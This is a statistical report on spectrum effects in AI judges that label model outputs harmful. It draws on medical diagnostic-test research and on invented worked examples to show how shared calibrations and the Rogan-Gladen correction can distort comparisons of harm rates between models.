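# Spectrum effects in AI judges: when compared models fail in different ways

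## Diagnostic tests, AI judges and the spectrum effect

An AI judge is an AI system, usually a language model, that reads another model's responses and labels each one harmful or harmless. Evaluators use judges because a safety test can produce many thousands of responses, and the people who could label them well are few and slow. One such person might be a toxicologist who knows whether an answer about a poison would really help a poisoner. The judge reads every response, and evaluators use the share it flags as harmful to estimate how often the tested model behaves harmfully.

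Judges make mistakes, and an evaluator can't tell how many from the flags alone. To estimate this, the evaluator can have experts label a few hundred of the same responses and compare the two sets of labels. The expert label is the reference, so a response counts as a failure if the expert calls it harmful, regardless of the judge's label. As an invented example, suppose the experts and the judge have both labelled 1,000 responses from one model.

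| | Failure (expert label) | Harmless (expert label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Judge leaves unflagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model's harm rate is the share of its responses that are failures, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The judge's sensitivity is the share of true failures that it flags (80 of 100, or 80%). Its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it leaves unflagged (855 of 900, or 95%). Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%), which equals one minus the specificity. Failures are called "positives" because the terms come from medicine, where a positive result points to disease.

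This judge flags 12.5% of the responses although only 10% are failures. It can also underestimate. If a model's harm rate were 30%, the same judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 24% of all responses correctly and another 3.5% wrongly, for a total of 27.5%. Rogan and Gladen (1978) pointed out in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people are ill. They also gave an adjustment, which requires the test's sensitivity and specificity. Expert labels are needed largely to estimate these two numbers. A few hundred labels yield both estimates, which can then be used to correct the judge's count over all the responses that no expert will read.

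The plan works only if the two numbers carry over from the labelled responses to the unlabelled ones, and from one tested model to the next. It treats sensitivity as a fixed property of the judge, regardless of which responses the judge grades. Medicine long treated diagnostic tests the same way, and the resulting problems are well documented.

### The warning of 1978

Feinstein, in *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, credits Yerushalmy with introducing the terms sensitivity and specificity in 1947. A patient who tests positive wants to know the chance that she is ill, which doctors call the positive predictive value, but that chance depends heavily on how common the disease is where she lives. Sensitivity and specificity were appealing because they seemed not to vary in this way. According to Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017), in *An ontological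 analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, Ledley and Lusted, whose article founded probabilistic reasoning in diagnosis, took both numbers to depend on the biology of the disease and on the test, and not on the group of people tested. A primer for medical researchers, *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, still calls the two measures "inherently stable" for practical purposes and leaves the exceptions aside as an advanced topic.

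Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, warned that a test may look better than it is, both at confirming disease and at excluding it, if researchers evaluate it on too narrow a range of patients with the disease or people without it. Their two examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test, a blood test for cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, used to detect bacterial infection. Both had met with early optimism and then disillusionment, which better studies might have prevented. They also said that a test will look too good unless the person who interprets it and the person who establishes the true diagnosis work independently. The same problem arises when an expert sees an AI judge's verdict before labelling a response.

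The "spectrum" in their title is the range of patients, from barely to gravely ill among those with the disease, and from plainly well to ill with something similar among those without it. A test shows a spectrum effect when its sensitivity or specificity varies with the kind of case it is used on.

Barton and colleagues illustrate the spectrum effect with rheumatoid arthritis. In their example, about 80% of people with the disease carry an antibody called rheumatoid factor. A test that detected the antibody perfectly would have a sensitivity of 80% for the disease, because it would miss everyone without the antibody. But the antibody is more common in juvenile arthritis that begins at a later age, so the same test would have a higher sensitivity among patients with later onset and a lower one among those with early onset. Barton and colleagues conclude that the phrase "the sensitivity of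 the test" is incomplete, because sensitivity depends on the test, the disease and the group of people tested.

They also distinguish the disease from the reference test used as a proxy for it. A biopsy can be wrong, and researchers can biopsy only a sample, so a study measures agreement with the biopsy in that sample and uses it to estimate the true sensitivity in the wider group. With an AI judge, the judge is the test under study and the expert label is the biopsy. The group is everything one model writes in response to one set of prompts, so a second model forms a second group.

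### Why errors gather near the cut-off

The antibody example has two distinct kinds of patient, but most diseases range gradually from mild to severe. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) describe a simple model of such diseases in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Each person has a true value X of some trait, such as fasting blood glucose, and has the disease if X is above a cut-off (7.0 mmol/L in their diabetes example). Nobody observes X. The doctor has only a measurement Z, which differs from X by some error, and diagnoses the disease if Z is above the cut-off.

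Someone whose true glucose is 12 mmol/L has diabetes by a wide margin, and a measurement error will hardly ever be large enough to bring the result below 7.0. Someone at 7.1 also has diabetes by the same definition, but a small downward error is enough to produce a negative result. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol/L (any fixed error size gives the same pattern). The test then detects a person at 8.0 about 98% of the time and a person at 7.1 about 58% of the time. Errors are also more common near the threshold among healthy people, who have a 42% chance of a false positive at 6.9 and about a 2% chance at 6.0.

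Write p(x) for the chance that a person with true value x tests positive. Then

- sensitivity = the average of p(X) over people whose X is above the cut-off;
- specificity = the average of 1 − p(X) over people whose X is below it.

The function p describes the instrument and is the same at every clinic. The averages vary because they depend on which patients are tested. If four in five diabetics at one clinic have a true value of 8.0 and the rest have 7.1, the test's sensitivity there is about 90%. At a clinic with the proportions reversed, it is about 66%, even though the machine and its error are the same.

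Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two versions of the model. In the first, X follows a single bell curve, and they moved the whole curve up or down while holding the cut-off at 7. When the curve sits low, few people have the disease and most of those who do are only just above the cut-off, so sensitivity drops. Most healthy people are also far below the cut-off, so specificity rises. Over the range they explored, sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30%. In the second version, X has two humps, one for the healthy and one for the ill, with few people in between.

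With 20% of people ill in each case, the test has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% in the single-hump population, and 98% and 99% in the two-hump population. In every thousand people, it misses 30 of the 200 who are ill in the first population and 4 in the second. The paper attributes the difference to how many people are close to the cut-off. The spectrum effect can therefore appear even when disease is equally common in both populations, though it often accompanies a difference in prevalence.

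Two-hump populations arise easily in research. One example is a pregnancy test tried out in an antenatal clinic, where the women are either definitely pregnant or the friends and relatives of women who are. The test would do worse in the wider community, where some women are in the first days of pregnancy. Case-control studies, which recruit the ill from one place and the healthy from another, tend to have the same defect. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, warns that this kind of sampling often picks people whose true state is more clear-cut than in ordinary practice. The size of the effect is uncertain. Catalog of Bias' *Spectrum bias* reports a review in which studies of severe cases and healthy controls overstated accuracy the most, by a factor of 4.9 in the diagnostic odds ratio (the odds of a positive result among the ill divided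 by the odds among the healthy). However, the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so the result is compatible with no overstatement at all. Other case-control designs in the same review gave estimates similar to those of ordinary cohort studies.

Usher-Smith and colleagues give a made-up example of how the spectrum effect matters to someone using a test's reported accuracy. A family doctor, Dr B, is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and sore throats, about 10% of whom have such an infection. He finds two reports on the test. The first compared 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from the orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 97%. The second tested a cross-section of the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. With the first pair of figures,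 1,000 of Dr B's patients would yield 97 true positives and 27 false positives, so a positive result would mean a 78% chance of infection. With the second pair, they would yield 72 of each, so the chance would be 50%. Both studies may have been reported honestly, but only the second tested people similar to Dr B's patients.

An evaluator of AI systems can easily end up in Dr B's position. A validation set made of textbook harmful answers and everyday small talk is like a hospital clinic with orthopaedic controls. The judge's sensitivity on that set is a poor guide to its sensitivity on a model whose failures are close to the line. If one tested model fails blatantly and another subtly, the judge can miss more of the second model's failures even though it treats both models alike. In the terms of the statistical model, X would be how harmful a response really is, the cut-off would be the expert's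 line, and Z would be the judge's impression. The analogy is imperfect in that glucose has a single scale, whereas a response can be hard to classify for reasons other than mildness, as with the patients who had arthritis but no antibody.

### What happened with real tests

The best-known case is the dipstick test for urinary tract infection, which Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues (1992) studied in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*. The study included 366 consecutive adults at an urban emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before testing, the clinician recorded each patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of infection. Laboratory staff who did not know these estimates then did the dipstick test and a bacterial culture, which served as the reference. The dipstick's sensitivity was 92% among the 107 patients who had many of the characteristic symptoms and whom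 clinicians had judged more likely than not to be infected. It was 56% among the other 259.

The confidence interval for the first figure is 82% to 98%. For the second, the published abstract gives 3% to 79%. The 3% looks like a misprint, but even the 79% is below the first group's lower limit. The design is good on the points that matter, because the study enrolled consecutive patients rather than selecting clear cases, and symptoms could not have influenced the people reading the strips. The study shows that sensitivity varied with the clinical picture, but it doesn't establish what in the urine caused the variation.

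*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) comes closer to identifying a mechanism. It is also the nearest medical equivalent of comparing two AI models with one judge. The study looked at *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in 106 shipyard workers in northern Portugal and 102 hospital outpatients in Maputo, Mozambique, all of whom had indigestion. The test was histology, in which a pathologist looks for the bacteria in a stained slice of stomach lining. The reference was a genetic test, the polymerase chain reaction (PCR). Two experienced pathologists assessed the samples from both countries by the same criteria.

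| | Portugal | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|
| Infected according to PCR | 98.1% | 93.1% |
| Infected according to histology | 95.3% | 63.7% |
| Sensitivity of histology | 96.2% (100 of 104) | 66.3% (63 of 95) |
| Mild colonization, among those positive on both tests | 5.0% | 20.6% |

The two groups differ by 5 percentage points on PCR but by more than 30 on histology. Anyone who had only the histology results would have reported a large difference between Portuguese and Mozambican patients, when most of it came from what the pathologists could see. The likely reason, shown in the last row, is that more of the Mozambican patients had sparse bacteria, and an examiner can overlook a few organisms on a slide. The 20.6% probably understates how many had sparse bacteria, because the researchers could grade density only where histology had found an infection, and the infections it missed were presumably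 even sparser.

The study has weaknesses. The laboratory ran the PCR on frozen tissue in Portugal but on paraffin-embedded tissue in Mozambique, where it also used a less reliable method to read the results. Lunet and colleagues reply that if PCR missed infections in the Mozambican samples, the true sensitivity of histology there would be even lower, and the gap wider. The groups also differed in sex, age and medical history. Earlier treatment for the infection is the most obvious alternative explanation for the gap, but restricting the analysis to patients who reported none barely changed the Mozambican figure (66.1%). This is evidence against that explanation, though these self-reports may not be reliable.

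To judge how common the effect is, we need to look at many tests rather than two striking cases. The broad surveys have used disease prevalence as a stand-in for the patient spectrum, because studies nearly always report prevalence. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic accuracy, which found a statistically significant association between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity in about one in three. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each additional point of prevalence. Prevalence can easily differ by 40 points between a screening programme and a specialist clinic, and specificity would then differ by 4 to 20 points. In a larger collection of studies, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that higher prevalence went with higher sensitivity and lower specificity, as in the single-hump simulation.

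Prevalence cannot be the direct cause. Sensitivity is calculated over ill people only, so adding healthy people to the sample doesn't change it. Places with more disease must also tend to have different disease, usually more advanced, and healthy people who are less obviously healthy. Prevalence is therefore a crude stand-in for spectrum. The two-thirds of meta-analyses without a significant association may include both tests that really are stable and tests whose spectrum varied in ways that prevalence didn't track. I would read the one-in-three figure as closer to how often this crude measure detects the spectrum effect than to how often the effect occurs.

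### Effect or bias

Writers disagree about whether to call this "spectrum bias" or "spectrum effect". The first term grew out of Ransohoff and Feinstein's discussion, though they did not use it. Mulherin and Miller argued for "spectrum effect" in 2002, because variation between subgroups is a property of the test and becomes a bias only when an analysis ignores it. Usher-Smith and colleagues agree.

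*Spectrum bias* (Willis, 2008) keeps the older term "bias" but describes the problem in a way that suits both camps. Studies tend to report a weighted average of a test's performance over a broad population. On this account, the average is a sound description of the study's own patients, but it may be wrong for an individual patient or for a practice with a different mix of cases.

A third group of authors draws the distinction differently, which requires two more terms. The positive likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. It is how many times more likely a positive result is in someone with the disease than in someone without it. For the judge in the first table, it is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. The odds that a response is a failure are 1 to 9 before the judge flags it and 16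 to 9 afterward, a post-test probability of 64%, or 80 in 125. The negative likelihood ratio, (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, is the corresponding multiplier for a negative result.

Goehring, Perrier and Morabia (2003), in *Spectrum bias*, proposed using the term "bias" only when a subgroup's likelihood ratio differs from that of the whole population, because only then would a doctor who uses the overall figure get the wrong probability for a patient. They reviewed 15 published examples and discussed three in detail. The dipstick test and the electrocardiogram for an enlarged heart in people of different body mass showed bias in this sense, but the exercise electrocardiogram for coronary disease did not. They noted that sensitivity and specificity usually move in opposite directions from one subgroup to another, so the ratio between the likelihood ratios tends to hold steady. They concluded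 that spectrum effect is more common than spectrum bias.

Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, applied this definition to the cervical smear test, using data on 1,781 French women. Some had come for routine screening and others had come to a referral clinic after an abnormal smear. All had a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, with a biopsy if it showed anything abnormal. Because every woman had this reference examination regardless of her smear result, verification bias, the distortion that arises when a test's result determines who gets checked, does not affect the figures. The results below are for the routine reading of the smears. HPV stands for human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer.

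| Group | Women | With disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | Negative likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 1,320 | 5% | 70% | 94% | 12.3 | 0.32 |
| Referral clinic | 461 | 62% | 93% | 60% | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| HPV negative | 1,244 | 6% | 64% | 93% | 9.3 | 0.38 |
| HPV positive | 537 | 53% | 95% | 76% | 4.0 | 0.07 |
| Under 35 | 981 | 16% | 89% | 92% | 11.7 | 0.12 |
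| 35 and over | 800 | 25% | 88% | 87% | 6.8 | 0.14 |

When the screened and referred women are pooled, the smear test has a sensitivity of about 88% and a specificity of about 90%, a combination that describes neither group. The pooled sensitivity is close to the referral clinic's because four in five of the women with disease came from the clinic, and the pooled specificity is close to that of screening because most of the healthy women came from screening. A doctor who applied the pooled figures to a referred woman with a positive smear would estimate her chance of disease at 93%, instead of the 79% given by the figures for her own group.

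Elie and Coste then fitted regression models to see which characteristics mattered after adjusting for the others. HPV status, setting and age all changed the sensitivity or specificity. Only HPV status and setting also changed the likelihood ratios, so in their vocabulary these two produced a spectrum bias, while age produced only a spectrum effect. But when pathologists read the slides again without knowing the women's history, HPV status and age counted as sources of bias, and setting no longer did. Specificity in the referral clinic rose from 60% to 77%. Elie and Coste infer that the routine readers' knowledge of the context had influenced their verdicts. Part of the apparent difference between patients therefore came from what the readers expected to find. The same complication can arise with an AI judge that is told, or can infer, which model produced the output it is reading.

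Their distinction is sensible for a doctor with a patient in front of her. I find it less satisfactory as a general definition, because the two likelihood ratios together determine the sensitivity and the specificity (specificity, for example, is (LR+ − 1) / (LR+ − LR−)). If sensitivity or specificity differs between two groups, at least one likelihood ratio must differ too, so a spectrum effect with no spectrum bias is strictly impossible. The regressions can show only that the difference in likelihood ratios is small, confined to one kind of result, or too slight for the sample to detect. Age can therefore count as a source of bias in one reading of the slides and not in another reading of the same slides.

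A more practical objection applies to AI judges. An evaluator who compares harm rates counts flags rather than asking how likely a flagged response is to be a failure, and the count depends directly on the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose two groups of responses each have a harm rate of 20%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90% on the first group, but 72% and 92% on the second. In both groups, the positive likelihood ratio is 9 and a flagged response has a 69% chance of being a failure. But the judge flags 26% of the first group and just under 21% of the second, so the comparison of harm rates is off by 5 points even though the positive results show no bias.

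From here on, this report follows Mulherin and Miller in using "spectrum effect" for any variation in a judge's sensitivity or specificity with the kind of case, and "spectrum bias" for the error that results when an analysis ignores that variation. Another advantage of this usage is that it places the bias in the analysis, which evaluators can correct even though they can't make subtle failures as easy to spot as blatant ones.

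### Harmless cases have a spectrum too

Most discussion of the spectrum effect is about variation among people with the disease, which affects sensitivity, but people without it vary just as much, and this affects specificity. Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that few biological markers are specific to one disease, so false positives come from similar conditions. For example, B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker for heart failure, also rises in kidney failure and in high blood pressure in the lungs. A study that recruits its healthy controls from an orthopaedic clinic will include few people with these conditions. The smear test's specificity was 94% in screening and 60% in the referral clinic, a larger gap than in its sensitivity, though the expectations of the people reading the smears may account for part of it.

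For a judge, the equivalent of kidney failure is a harmless response that looks like a harmful one, such as a safe explanation of how a nerve agent acts on the body, a refusal that repeats the request before declining it, or a grim scene in a novel. One model may produce many of these, while another that refuses every delicate question in a single line produces almost none. The judge will then have a lower specificity on the first model because of its harmless responses alone.

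When failures are rare, a change in specificity can matter more than any change in sensitivity. The judge in the first table has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Given 1,000 responses from a model with a harm rate of 2%, it flags 16 of the 20 failures and 49 of the 980 harmless responses, or 6.5% of the total. Halving its sensitivity lowers the flag rate to 5.7%. Lowering its specificity by three points instead, to 92%, raises the flag rate to 9.4%, an increase larger than the model's harm rate.

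## How an even-handed judge comes to miss more of one model's failures

A judge can treat two models identically and still catch most of one model's failures while missing almost half of the other's. The argument has three premises:

1. The judge's sensitivity depends on the kind of failure. It may flag nearly every response that gives complete instructions for making a poison, for example, but miss many that slip one dangerous detail into a page of sensible advice.
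2. The two models have different failure mixes.
3. Within a kind, the judge treats the models alike. A subtle failure has the same chance of drawing a flag whichever model wrote it.

It follows that the judge's overall sensitivity differs between the models, except where the differences in mix happen to cancel.

The first two premises are empirical, and either could be false for a particular judge or pair of models. The third defines "even-handed" here. Real judges may violate it, and an evaluator can test for that, but if we assume it holds, the gap can still arise without favouritism. Hiding the models' names from an even-handed judge won't close the gap, because such a judge doesn't use them.

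### Sensitivity as a weighted average

Sort a model's failures into kinds that don't overlap and that cover every failure. Let w_mk be the share of model m's failures that are of kind k, and let s_k be the judge's sensitivity to that kind. Now pick one of model m's failures at random. The chance that it is of kind k is w_mk, and if it is, the chance that the judge flags it is s_k. Multiplying the two and adding up over the kinds gives the judge's overall sensitivity for model m:

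Se_m = Σ_k w_mk s_k

The weights w carry the model's subscript because of premise 2, and the sensitivities s do not because of premise 3. The two diabetes clinics described earlier had the same structure, with one measuring device and different shares of patients close to the cut-off. Subtracting one model's sensitivity from the other's gives

Se_A − Se_B = Σ_k (w_Ak − w_Bk) s_k

Each kind of failure contributes its share of A's failures minus its share of B's, with the difference multiplied by the judge's sensitivity to that kind. If A has a larger share of the failures that are easy for the judge to catch and B has a larger share of the hard ones, the sum is positive, so the judge catches a larger share of A's failures than of B's.

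### Two models with the same harm rate

Suppose that models A and B each answer 2,000 prompts, and that each produces 200 failures by the expert label. Both harm rates are therefore 10%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for blatant failures, 0.70 for partial ones and 0.40 for subtle ones. Most of A's failures are blatant and most of B's are subtle. (The numbers are invented, and the counts are what one would expect on average.)

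| Kind of failure | Judge's sensitivity | A's failures | Caught | B's failures | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 0.95 | 120 | 114 | 20 | 19 |
| Partial | 0.70 | 60 | 42 | 60 | 42 |
| Subtle | 0.40 | 20 | 8 | 120 | 48 |
| All | | 200 | 164 | 200 | 109 |

The judge's overall sensitivity is 164/200 = 0.82 for A and 109/200 = 0.545 for B, even though its sensitivity in every row is the same for both models. Its false-positive rate is 1% for both, which adds 18 false flags among each model's 1,800 harmless responses. In total, it flags 182 of A's responses (9.1%) and 127 of B's (6.35%).

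An evaluator with only the flags would report that A behaves harmfully about 43% more often than B, and the difference would be statistically significant by the usual test. If the responses are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 2.75-point difference runs from about 1.1 to 4.4, which excludes zero. Collecting more responses would strengthen the false conclusion, because the interval would narrow around 2.75 rather than around the true difference of zero.

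The judge's accuracy would not raise much suspicion either. It labels 97.3% of A's responses and 94.6% of B's correctly. Both figures are high because nine-tenths of the responses are harmless, and the judge labels nearly all of those correctly.

Ranking the models by flags can even put them in the wrong order. If B's harm rate were 14%, the judge would flag about 8.5% of its responses, still fewer than A's 9.1%. B would look safer than A as long as its harm rate was below about 15.1%, which is 1.5 times A's harm rate.

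The gap in sensitivity can't exceed d multiplied by the difference between the judge's highest and lowest sensitivities, where d is the share of one model's failures that would have to change kind to match the other model's mix. In the example, 100 of A's 200 failures would have to change from blatant to subtle, so d is 0.5 and the limit is 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.275. The example reaches this limit because all of the change is from the easiest kind to detect to the hardest. If B's extra failures were partial instead of subtle, the gap would be only 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.125.

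When the two models have equal harm rates and equal false-positive rates, the false gap in their flag rates is the harm rate multiplied by the gap in sensitivity, here 0.10 × 0.275, or 2.75 percentage points. At a harm rate of 1%, the false gap would be only about a quarter of a point, even though the judge would still miss 18% of one model's failures and 45% of the other's.

### Correcting the flag rate

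The standard remedy for an imperfect judge is the adjustment from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, now known as the Rogan-Gladen correction. It follows in a few lines, which *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* sets out. Let h be a model's harm rate, f its flag rate, and Se and Sp the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The flags consist of failures that the judge catches and harmless responses that it flags by mistake:

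f = Se × h + (1 − Sp) × (1 − h)

Collecting the terms that contain h gives f = (Se + Sp − 1) × h + (1 − Sp), and so

h = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the judge in the first table of this reference, the correction turns the flag rate of 12.5% into 0.075/0.75 = 10%, the true harm rate. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags failures and harmless responses equally often. The correction cannot be used when J is 0, because the flag rate then does not depend on the harm rate.

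An evaluator comparing A and B might pool the expert labels from both models and estimate a single sensitivity, (164 + 109)/400 = 0.6825. Specificity is 0.99 for both, so J is 0.6725. The pooled correction then gives

- for A, (0.091 − 0.01)/0.6725 = 12.0%;
- for B, (0.0635 − 0.01)/0.6725 = 8.0%.

The false gap has grown from 2.75 points to 4.1. The two corrected rates average 10%, which is right, so an evaluator who checked only the average would conclude that the correction had worked.

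The correction widens the gap because it magnifies any difference in flags. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that when two models share one calibration, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. This is right when the judge has the same error rates for both models, because an imperfect judge shrinks a real difference in harm rates by a factor of J, and dividing by J restores it. But the division also magnifies any difference produced by the models' failure mixes.

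Applying the same correction to both models also can't restore the right order, because a higher flag rate always gives a higher corrected rate as long as J is positive. If B's harm rate were 14% but its flag rate were lower than A's, no single pair of sensitivity and specificity values would reverse the ranking.

The correction works when it uses each model's own sensitivity. It gives 0.081/0.81 for A and 0.0535/0.535 for B, both 10%. The table compares the choices of sensitivity, including the common case where an evaluator reuses one model's existing expert labels for a new model.

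| Sensitivity used | Corrected rate, A | Corrected rate, B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 9.1% | 6.35% | 2.75 |
| Pooled (0.6825) | 12.0% | 8.0% | 4.1 |
| A's for both (0.82) | 10.0% | 6.6% | 3.4 |
| B's for both (0.545) | 15.1% | 10.0% | 5.1 |
| Each model's own | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |

The true rates are the same in every row. All three ways of sharing a calibration do worse on the comparison than no correction.

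The histology study from Portugal and Mozambique provides a real example of the same error. If we correct the Mozambican figure of 63.7% using the Portuguese sensitivity, and ignore the few false positives, it rises only to about 66%, far below the 93.1% found by the genetic test.

Model-specific validation leaves fewer labels for estimating each model's error rates. Suppose the experts have time to label 1,000 responses, 500 chosen at random from each model. They would find about 50 failures per model. The variance formulas in Fiedler's paper and in the work by Lee and colleagues discussed below give approximate 95% intervals for the corrected gap. The interval runs from about 1.6 to 6.6 points if the labels are pooled, and from about −4.3 to 4.3 if each model's labels are kept separate. The pooled interval is much narrower but excludes the true gap. The separate-label interval includes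 it but is too wide to rule out a fairly large difference in either direction.

Other estimators have the same problem when they use labels from another model. The main alternative, prediction-powered inference, adjusts the judge's average verdict by the errors found in a labelled sample. A refined version, PPI++, is usually more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction, but that advantage comes from having labels on the model under test. Fiedler shows that if PPI++ has to use another model's labels and still give an unbiased answer when the judge's error rates are the same for both models, it becomes exactly the Rogan-Gladen correction.

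### The assumption behind a shared calibration

What would justify using one sensitivity for every model? Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, state the condition for carrying error rates over from a labelled dataset to an unlabelled one. The chance of each verdict, given the true label, must be the same in both:

Pr(verdict | true label) in the labelled data = Pr(verdict | true label) in the test data

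The condition allows the harm rate to differ between the two datasets. This is useful because evaluators often build a labelled set with plenty of failures, so that they can study the judge's mistakes, and then apply the judge to a model that fails rarely. Several other corrections give wrong estimates in this case. One, for example, uses the chance that a flagged response is a failure, which changes with the harm rate. Lee and colleagues ran a simulation in which half of the test items were correct answers, while the share of correct answers in the labelled set ranged from a quarter to three quarters. Of the five estimators they compared, only the Rogan-Gladen correction stayed unbiased throughout.

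Lee and colleagues defend the condition by noting that evaluators normally use the same judge with the same prompt on both datasets. This is a good reason to expect the judge's sensitivity to each *kind* of failure to stay the same. It is a much weaker reason to expect the overall sensitivity to stay the same, because that is an average weighted by how common each kind is among a dataset's failures, and this mix can differ between datasets even when the judge and prompt are the same.

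The assumption can be read in a strong sense or a weak one. In the strong sense, the verdict depends on nothing about a response except its true label. All failures then have the same chance of drawing a flag, whether blatant or subtle. This contradicts premise 1 directly. In the weak sense, the average chance of a flag among failures merely happens to be equal in the two datasets. That is compatible with premise 1, since two datasets with the same failure mix would satisfy it. But if the labelled data come from model A and the test data from model B, the condition becomes

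Σ_k w_Ak s_k = Σ_k w_Bk s_k

and premises 1 and 2 together make this false, apart from cases where the differences cancel. In the worked example, the left side is 0.82 and the right side is 0.545.

Lee and colleagues similarly note, among their limitations, that response length, style or type of prompt could affect the judge differently in the two datasets, which would violate the assumption. They suggest that future work estimate separate error rates within strata, such as short and long responses, correct within each stratum and then add up the results. This suits the problem, but only the expert labels reveal which responses are subtle failures. Strata for the unlabelled responses therefore have to be based on features that can be measured without an expert, such as length.

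Their evidence doesn't test whether a calibration based on one model's labels works for other models. The simulation gave the judge the same error rates in both datasets. They also tried the method on six language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and the correction reduced the bias for all six. But they randomly split each model's own human-labelled comparisons, using 10% to estimate the judge's errors and 90% to check the result, so both parts had the same mix of cases on average. The result therefore supports validating the judge separately for each model.

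The same condition applies in epidemiology. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation study of pandemic surveillance, uses the Rogan-Gladen correction on weekly test results and notes that the correction is unbiased in large samples "under constant test characteristics", a condition that spectrum effects violate.

Fiedler works out how large the error becomes when the condition fails. Let c be the model that supplied the expert labels, and m the model whose flag rate the evaluator wants to correct. In large samples, the corrected rate for m is off by

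[h_m × (Se_m − Se_c) − (1 − h_m) × (Sp_m − Sp_c)] / J_c

For B with A's labels, this is 0.10 × (0.545 − 0.82)/0.81, or −3.4 points, which matches the 6.6% in the table. A weaker judge has a smaller J, so a given mismatch distorts the result more. In one of Fiedler's simulations, J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, and the true gap in accuracy was 5 points. The shared correction had a larger bias than the raw judge scores, and its confidence intervals contained the true value less often.

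The two terms in brackets have very different weights. Fiedler treats correct answers as the positives, and most answers in his examples are correct, so a mismatch in sensitivity matters more there. Specificity matters more when the positives are rare failures. At a harm rate of 10%, a one-point mismatch in specificity counts as much as nine points in sensitivity. The worked example gave both models the same false-positive rate to keep the arithmetic simple, but a difference in their harmless responses could easily change the result. If the judge wrongly flagged 73 of B's harmless responses instead of 18, a false-positive rate of 4.1%, B would have 182 flags, the same as A, and the comparison would be right only because the two errors cancelled out.

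Summary measures of the judge's quality can hide such mismatches. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines attack success rates, the share of attempts to provoke harmful behaviour that a judge counts as successful. It describes two systems, each with a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Yet the judge reports an average success rate of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

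Youden's J is 0.6 for both systems here, so a check for equal J would also pass. But an evaluator who applied the first system's error rates to the second would get (0.60 − 0.16)/0.6, or 73%, instead of 50%. Fiedler proposes reporting the difference in J between models as a warning sign, and says that a difference compatible with zero is necessary but not sufficient for sharing a calibration. In this example the difference is exactly zero, and the estimate is still 23 points too high. The comparison needs sensitivity and specificity to match separately, or at least for their differences to cancel in the formula above.

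### Two edge cases and an accident

If the argument is right, the false gap should vanish when premise 1 or premise 2 fails. To make premise 2 fail, suppose that both models have the same mix of 70 blatant, 60 partial and 70 subtle failures, and that the judge is as uneven as before. On average it catches 66.5 + 42 + 28 = 136.5 of the 200 failures from each model, a sensitivity of 0.6825. It flags 7.7% of each model's responses. This underestimates the 10% harm rate by the same amount for both models, and the pooled correction brings both back to 10%.

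In this case, a shared correction also recovers a real difference. If B's harm rate rose to 15% with no change in its failure mix, the judge would flag 11.1% of its responses. The raw gap would be 3.4 points, and dividing it by 0.6725 would restore the true gap of 5 points.

Now drop premise 1 instead, and let the mixes differ as in the original example. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.6825 to every kind of failure would catch 136.5 of A's 200 failures and 136.5 of B's. The mixes no longer matter because every term in the weighted average is the same. This judge is quite poor, since it misses almost a third of even the most blatant failures, while the original judge catches 95% of those. But it is better than the original judge for comparing models with a shared correction. An evaluator choosing between judges should therefore consider how evenly each judge performs across kinds of failure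 as well as its average sensitivity.

The accidental case, in which the mixes differ but the overall sensitivities agree, needs at least three kinds of failure. With only two, the gap is (w_A1 − w_B1) × (s_1 − s_2), which is zero only if the mixes are equal or the sensitivities are. With three, a model whose failures are all moderately hard to catch can match one with a mix of easy and hard ones. Suppose one model has 220 partial failures, and another has 120 blatant and 100 subtle ones. The judge catches 154 in each case, or 70%. But if a new version of the judge caught 80% of partial failures and was otherwise unchanged, its sensitivity would be 80% for the first model and still 70% for the second. Equal sensitivities measured with one judge are therefore weak evidence that two models have the same failure mix, and they don't guarantee that a shared correction will be safe with the next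 judge.

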